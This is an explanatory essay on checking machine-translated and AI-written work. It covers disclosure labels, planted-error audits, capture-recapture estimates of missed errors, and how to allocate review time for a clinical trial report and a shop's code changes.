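Disclosure could also help reviewers choose what to check. A reviewer of machine translation can look for missing negations, while human translation calls for more attention to spelling. In Li and Daems' study, the human literary translation misspelled "calendar" as "calender", and only one of the eight students who revised it mentioned this as a clue to its origin.

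But targeted checks work only if reviewers know which errors to expect. One student took a mistranslated term as a sign of a human translator, believing that machines usually get terminology right. Someone with that belief might check terms less carefully after seeing the label "machine translation".

The main argument against disclosure is that it can lead reviewers to judge the origin instead of the work. Newcomers to a software project are especially at risk, because reviewers know little else about them. A newcomer may have used AI heavily but still tested and understood every line. If maintainers reject such work without reviewing it, honest contributors have a reason to hide their use of AI.

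Afroz and colleagues, also cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, studied how AI-generated contributions affect open-source projects. They found that the merge rate for one-time contributors' pull requests was 18% lower than they estimated it would otherwise have been. Either worse contributions or warier maintainers could explain the difference.

A label may also make the work easier to correct. Girletti cites an older argument that people find it easier to correct a machine's output than a colleague's hard work. Daems and Macken's results offer little support for this, since the professionals in their study improved machine translation most when they believed a colleague had written it.

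On balance, telling reviewers seems the better policy. It supports accountability even if reviewers don't find more errors, and those who aren't told will guess the origin anyway. The evidence that disclosure leads to needless edits is also weak, since Scansani and colleagues found no significant increase. But companies shouldn't count on a label to improve error detection, and they should be careful about the lower pay and lighter checks that often come with it.

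### When nearly all the work carries the same label

At a company like the one He and colleagues studied, about nine in ten changes would carry an "AI-generated" label, so the label would hardly help reviewers decide where to spend their time, even if AI-written code has more defects.

Suppose a company has 1,000 changes, 900 of them written by AI, and that 10% of the AI-written changes and 5% of the others contain a defect. A label on the AI-written changes covers 90 of the 95 defective ones, but a reviewer who reads only labelled changes still has 900 to read. Now suppose that in 200 changes no test runs the new lines, and that 50 of these changes are defective. If the reviewer starts with these 200, one in four of the changes they read will have a defect, compared with one in ten of the labelled changes.

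People may also stop noticing a label that appears everywhere, much as the editors in *QE4PE* left many highlighted errors uncorrected. The label "AI-generated" is also ambiguous, since it might mean that an assistant completed one line or that an agent wrote the whole change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* defines AI-authored pull requests by how reviewers perceive them, because reviewers rarely know how each line was produced.

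A short note can be much more useful:

| Bare label | Specific information |
|---|---|
| Machine translation | A machine translated the whole report. A post-editor compared the results section with the German, but only read the English of the other sections. |
| AI-generated | An assistant wrote the function and its tests. The developer checked orders of €50 and €150 against the requirement, but not an order of exactly €100. |

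Each note identifies work that nobody has done. The reviser can start with the sections nobody has compared with the German, and the code reviewer can test an order of €100 straight away.

The notes could also give revisers false confidence. A reviser who reads that someone has compared the results section with the German may skip it, as Teixeira's translator skipped exact matches, and never see the missing "not". The note should therefore describe the check without declaring the section correct, and whether a second person repeats the comparison should depend on the client's requirements.

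Notes can be wrong too, particularly if an AI assistant writes them, and wrong notes can mislead reviewers, as the description of the faulty Selenium change did. Developers can guard against this by including the test itself, so that reviewers can run it and see which inputs it covers. Translation software can record which segments came from a machine and who confirmed them, but this doesn't show whether that person read the source.

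## Measuring how many errors a review misses

A post-editor who confirms 200 segments without changing any may have found nothing to correct or may have stopped reading, and the finished file looks the same either way. Counting corrections doesn't show how thorough a review was, because the count also depends on the draft and on what the reviewer considers an error. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of annotators who had marked errors in the same German translations by the same method. One group marked 0.53 errors per segment and the other 3.37. To judge a review, a manager needs to know something about the errors it missed, and the most direct way to find out is to plant errors in the draft and count how many the reviewer misses.

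### Planting errors and counting the catches

If a reviewer corrects 15 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 75%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%, so the reviewer may be missing anywhere from about 9% to 49% of such errors. If the reviewer corrects 60 of 80, the interval narrows to about 64–84%.

These intervals assume that each planted error is a separate test. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tested AI reviewers on eight pieces of code with planted defects, giving each set-up three attempts at each piece. One set-up found the defect in 22 of 24 attempts and another in 14, a difference that looks significant if all the attempts are independent (p = 0.017). But the three attempts at a piece usually all succeeded or all failed, and when Kwon counted by piece of code, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.0625). Similarly, a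 company that gives ten post-editors the same two planted errors gets 20 results, but mostly learns how hard those two errors are to find.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed seeding programs with defects before testing (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, 1997). If the reviewer who caught 15 of 20 planted errors also corrected 30 real ones, those 30 are presumably about 75% of the real errors, so the draft had about 40 and about 10 remain. Across the confidence interval for that 75%, the estimate of remaining errors ranges from 3 to 29.

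The estimate works only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Briand and colleagues cite the software engineer John Musa's objection that planted errors are much easier to find. If the reviewer corrects 30 real errors, and those are only half of the total, another 30 remain.

### Choosing, recording and removing planted errors

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, planted 12 errors per 100 segments to check whether professional translators were paying attention while they graded translations. One sentence read "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". The translators marked the planted passage only 56% of the time, but they gave the corrupted version a lower score than the original 86% of the time, so they had probably noticed some errors that they didn't mark. When software had already marked other suspect passages,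 they marked the planted one 71% of the time. An auditor should therefore decide in advance whether a lower score counts as catching an error or whether the reviewer has to mark it.

Absurd errors can also change the behaviour the audit is supposed to measure. The translators accepted 84% of the software's marks before a document with a planted error and 73% in the document straight after it, perhaps because they had just seen the software miss something obvious.

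A better source is the company's own record of errors that earlier reviewers missed, such as a reversed negation that a client reported. These are less likely to be too easy to spot. The mix should resemble the errors that matter in the text, and a second translator should confirm that each one is really wrong. Software teams can put back old bugs that passed the automated tests, since the tests would catch any others before a reviewer saw them.

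For the trial report, the project manager plants the errors in a copy of the machine draft and keeps a register:

| Place | Correct text | Planted text | After post-editing | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 214 | did not relieve | relieved | Unchanged (missed) | Yes |
| Segment 305 | a year and a half | two and a half years | a year and a half (caught) | Not needed |
| Segment 388 | adverse events | side effects | reactions (changed, still wrong) | Yes |

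After the review, the manager restores every planted passage that is still wrong, and a second person checks each place in the final file against the register. The company must also keep the planted versions out of its translation memory, or next year's translator will receive "The drug relieved the symptoms" as an exact match. Developers can plant defects in a separate copy of the code that nobody can merge.

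The number of planted errors can also affect the share that reviewers catch. Volunteers at Distributed Proofreaders, who correct scanned books, find a smaller share of the errors on cleaner pages. *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, an undated page on the project's wiki, gives the same two explanations that were offered for post-editors: the remaining errors may be harder to find, or proofreaders may get bored when there is little to find. If boredom is the cause, the wiki page suggests, injecting errors could keep proofreaders alert. But an audit with many planted errors would then overestimate how much reviewers usually catch.

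### Comparing two independent readers

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the size of animal populations, needs no planted errors. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and then count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. In a review, two people read the same draft independently, and the errors that both find correspond to the marked animals in the second catch.

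Suppose one reader finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reader found 6 of the first reader's 12, or half. If that reader finds half of all errors, the 10 on the second list are half of the total, so the draft has 20. Together the two found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), and 4 remain. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, gives the general rule:

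**total errors ≈ A × B ÷ C**

**errors found by neither ≈ (A − C) × (B − C) ÷ C**

A and B are the numbers of errors the two readers found, and C is the number both found. A small change in C can change the estimate a lot. With 7 shared errors instead of 6, the estimate of missed errors falls to 2, and with 5 it rises to 7. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, therefore prefer a confidence interval to a single number.

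Both readers must start from the same uncorrected draft. If a reviser receives the post-editor's finished text, the post-editor has already removed the errors they found, so there is no overlap to count.

The formula also assumes that finding an error doesn't depend on how hard it is. In an invented draft, each reader catches 90% of 10 easy errors and 20% of 10 hard ones:

| Average | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
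|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Found by each reader | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Found by both | 8.1 | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Found by neither | 0.1 | 6.4 | 6.5 |

From these totals, the formula estimates that the draft contained 14.2 errors and that 0.7 remain, but 6.5 actually remain. The estimate is too low because the readers find the same easy errors, and the more their findings overlap, the fewer remaining errors the formula predicts. The method therefore works poorly on a fluent draft whose remaining errors are nearly all hard to notice, with a few easy ones among them.

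Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on real inspections at a NASA space flight centre, where software professionals had looked for defects in requirements documents. Two of the documents, for a cash machine and a parking garage, had 29 and 27 known defects. They combined the inspectors into every possible group of a given size and compared each group's estimate with the known number. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was satisfactory. With four or five, versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others were typically off by 5–16%.

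Few companies will pay four people to read the same translation. With two readers, a manager could correct the estimates by a fixed percentage based on past reviews, but *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content*, a follow-up from 2000, tried this kind of correction and found theoretical limits, which its data confirmed. Two readers can still provide a useful warning, because many errors probably remain if their lists barely overlap. A large overlap is weak evidence that the text is clean.

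### Reading a sample after the review

A manager can also have someone carefully check a random sample of the finished segments. If the sample contains no errors, the rate may still be above zero. A rule of thumb from medical statistics, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley, gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval:

**highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of segments checked without finding an error**

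If a random sample of 300 segments contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the share of all segments with an error is about 1%. If the true share were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 segments without an error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A job of 10,000 segments could therefore still have about 100 with an error. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take a sample of about 3,000 segments with no errors.

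The rule assumes that the person checking the sample finds every error in it. If they catch only 60% of errors, the 300 segments count as 180, and the limit rises to about 1.7%. Two people can check the sample independently to get some idea of what each misses, although they may overlook the same hard errors.

The segments also have to be drawn from across the whole job. Errors tend to cluster where a post-editor was tired or didn't know the subject, so 300 consecutive segments give a less precise estimate of the error rate than 300 scattered ones. Kwon found no wrong claims among 178 that AI reviewers had made about code, but declined to give an upper limit on the rate of wrong claims, partly because the claims were not independent.

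Results from earlier jobs can make a clean sample more informative. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for using prior knowledge instead of relying on the rule of three alone. If checks of similar jobs by the same team had found errors in 2 of 400 segments, adding the 300 clean ones would give 2 in 700, or about 0.3%. That is a better guide than "below 1%" if the text, the MT system and the deadline are comparable.

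### Warning signs in the records

Checking every job this way is expensive, so managers may look for signs of careless review in data they already have. Picinini and Ueffing did this with the eBay descriptions. They calculated how much the post-editor had changed the machine draft of each segment, then plotted a running average over the last 30 segments. The average was lowest near segments 221 and 441, but when they read those stretches, they confirmed incomplete editing only in the second. They also plotted the share of the last 30 segments that had no changes, which also peaked near segment 441.

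One of the two low points was therefore a false alarm, even with an old statistical system that left plenty to correct. With better drafts, stretches without changes become normal. If segments need changes independently of one another, the chance that 30 in a row need none is:

| Segments that need no change | Chance that the next 30 need none |
|---|---|
| 50% | Less than one in a billion |
| 80% | 0.1% |
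| 95% | 21% |
| 98% | 55% |

The plot is still useful for choosing where to look, because rereading 30 segments takes little time. But it can't detect a post-editor who changes a comma in every segment and never reads the source.

Review speed has a similar weakness, because clean work is quicker to review. *Your Code Review Process Is Optimized for the Wrong Failure Mode* (2026), a blog post with no data of its own to support its advice, suggests checking whether reviewers spend less time per line on changes with more AI-generated code. If they do, it concludes, the team has a problem with automation bias, meaning too much trust in machines. Cleaner code could also explain the difference. At Distributed Proofreaders, the time per word falls as pages get cleaner, then levels off at about 0.4 seconds, roughly the time it takes to read a word. Times below such a minimum are more suspicious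 than times below average. Nobody can compare a 20-word German sentence with its translation in one second, though someone may have read the whole page first and then confirmed its segments quickly.

Errors found after delivery are better evidence because they definitely got past the review. In the IBM program that Fagan studied, inspection found 82% of the known defects, according to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020). Inspection found 38 defects per thousand lines and unit tests found 8. If users had later reported another 10 per thousand lines, the percentage would have dropped to 68%.

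Late reports can also cause false alarms. A program that gains users will get more bug reports even if its code is no worse. And if excellent code has only two defects, and the reviewer finds one and a customer finds the other, the review missed half of the known defects, but two defects are too few to judge the reviewer by.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* used an algorithm to trace bugs to the pull requests that introduced them. In every period compared, a smaller share of the agents' merged pull requests than of human ones had introduced a bug, although only one of the differences was statistically significant. The agents may have written fewer bugs, or reviewers may have caught more of them before merging, and bugs reported after merging aren't enough to tell which.

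### Cost, trust and consent

Reviewers may reasonably see planted errors as a trap. Planted errors also add work, which is unpaid for a post-editor on a fixed rate per word. The company should pay for the added time and tell reviewers in advance that some jobs will contain planted errors, without saying which. Freelancers should be able to decline such jobs. Similarly, nobody should submit a planted bug to an open-source project unless the maintainers have agreed to it.

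Announcing the audit will probably make reviewers more careful, so the measured catch rate may be too high. If the extra care lasts, the client benefits. Secret audits would measure ordinary work more accurately, but reviewers who discover one may stop trusting the company, and some may spend their time looking for tricks instead of checking the text.

A company also shouldn't use a single audit to rank people. A post-editor who catches 75% of errors on average has about a 22% chance of catching six or fewer out of ten and a 24% chance of catching nine or ten, so two equally good people can easily get very different scores. Briand and colleagues warn that if inspectors have a target for the number of defects found, they may look for just enough to meet it, whatever the quality of the document. Audit results are more useful for finding weak points in the procedure. If most post-editors miss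 omissions, for instance, the company can change how they compare the texts.

A planted error that is left in by mistake could harm a patient. If a company can't guarantee that it will remove every one, it should plant errors only in a practice copy that never goes to the client, even though people may take practice work less seriously.

### Checking a trial report according to the harm

Checking time should go where it prevents the most harm:

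**harm prevented = errors expected × share the check catches × harm per error**

Distributed Proofreaders has made a rough calculation of when another proofreading is worthwhile. Correcting an error after publication takes about 47 minutes of people's time, including the time a reader spends reporting it. A volunteer can proofread about 7,050 words in that time, so another reading is worthwhile if it catches at least one error per 7,050 words. For a dosage instruction, it is worthwhile at a much lower error rate, because an error could do far more harm than the loss of 47 minutes.

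Suppose the trial report has 600 segments of 20 words each, and the company expects one serious error per 60 segments to remain after post-editing. It has five hours for further checks. The points for harm are the company's own judgement:

| Part of the report | Segments | Serious errors expected | Harm of each | Extra check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results and dosage | 120 | 2 | 100 points | A second person compares every segment with the German | 130 min |
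| Methods | 180 | 3 | 10 points | A targeted pass for negations, numbers and names | 30 min |
| Background | 300 | 5 | 1 point | A second person compares 60 random segments | 65 min |

The times for full comparison are based on the speed of Robert's revisers, and the time for the targeted pass is based on an assumed ten seconds per segment. If the second person catches 60% of the errors, comparing the results and dosage sections prevents 120 points of harm. Spending the same 130 minutes on passages spread evenly through the report would cover a fifth of it and prevent 28 points.

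Planting ten errors in the machine draft, then removing any that remain after post-editing and before the second person starts, takes another hour. If the post-editor misses most of the ten, the second person should also compare the full methods section. If the 60 background segments contain no errors, up to about 5% of the segments in that section could still contain some. The company may accept this for the background but not for the dosage instructions.

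Ten planted errors are too few to estimate the catch rate on one job reliably, so the company should combine the results of several jobs. After eight jobs it will have planted 80 errors, enough to notice a catch rate well below what it had assumed, as long as it varies the errors and doesn't test the same person every time.

### Dividing a code team's review hours

The online shop's developers merge 40 changes a week and spend half an hour reviewing each, 20 hours in all. They could divide the same hours differently:

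| Changes per week | What an error could do | Review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 that affect payments, logins or personal data | Cost customers money or expose their data | Two people review separately for an hour each | 10 |
| 18 ordinary features | Break a page | One person reviews for half an hour | 9 |
| 17 narrow changes, such as the colour of a button | Very little | Tests and an AI agent, and a person reads 3 at random for 20 minutes each | 1 |

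The free-shipping function belongs in the first group because it decides what customers pay. Its two reviewers work out the expected charges from the requirement and write down their findings before they see each other's comments or the agent's. At the end of the month, the team combines the lists from all the changes in this group. If the two combined lists contain 12 and 10 defects, with 6 in common, the reviewers probably missed at least 4.

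Planted defects will provide evidence more slowly. If the team lead puts back two old bugs a month, the team will need ten months to reach 20. Meanwhile, it can trace each bug that customers report to the change that caused it, and note who reviewed that change and whether the bug was visible in the changed lines.

A team needs its own figures because published results vary too widely to replace them. In *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016), inspections found a median of 30% of the defects, with results ranging from 8.5% to 92.7%. They found between 0.16 and 6 defects per person-hour, so 20 person-hours of review could find anywhere from about 3 to 120 defects.

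The three randomly chosen changes also test whether the team has sorted its work correctly. A developer might class a new banner as a narrow change because it contains only text. If the banner says shipping is free "from €100" but the function charges €4.90 on an order of exactly €100, the change should have been in the first group.
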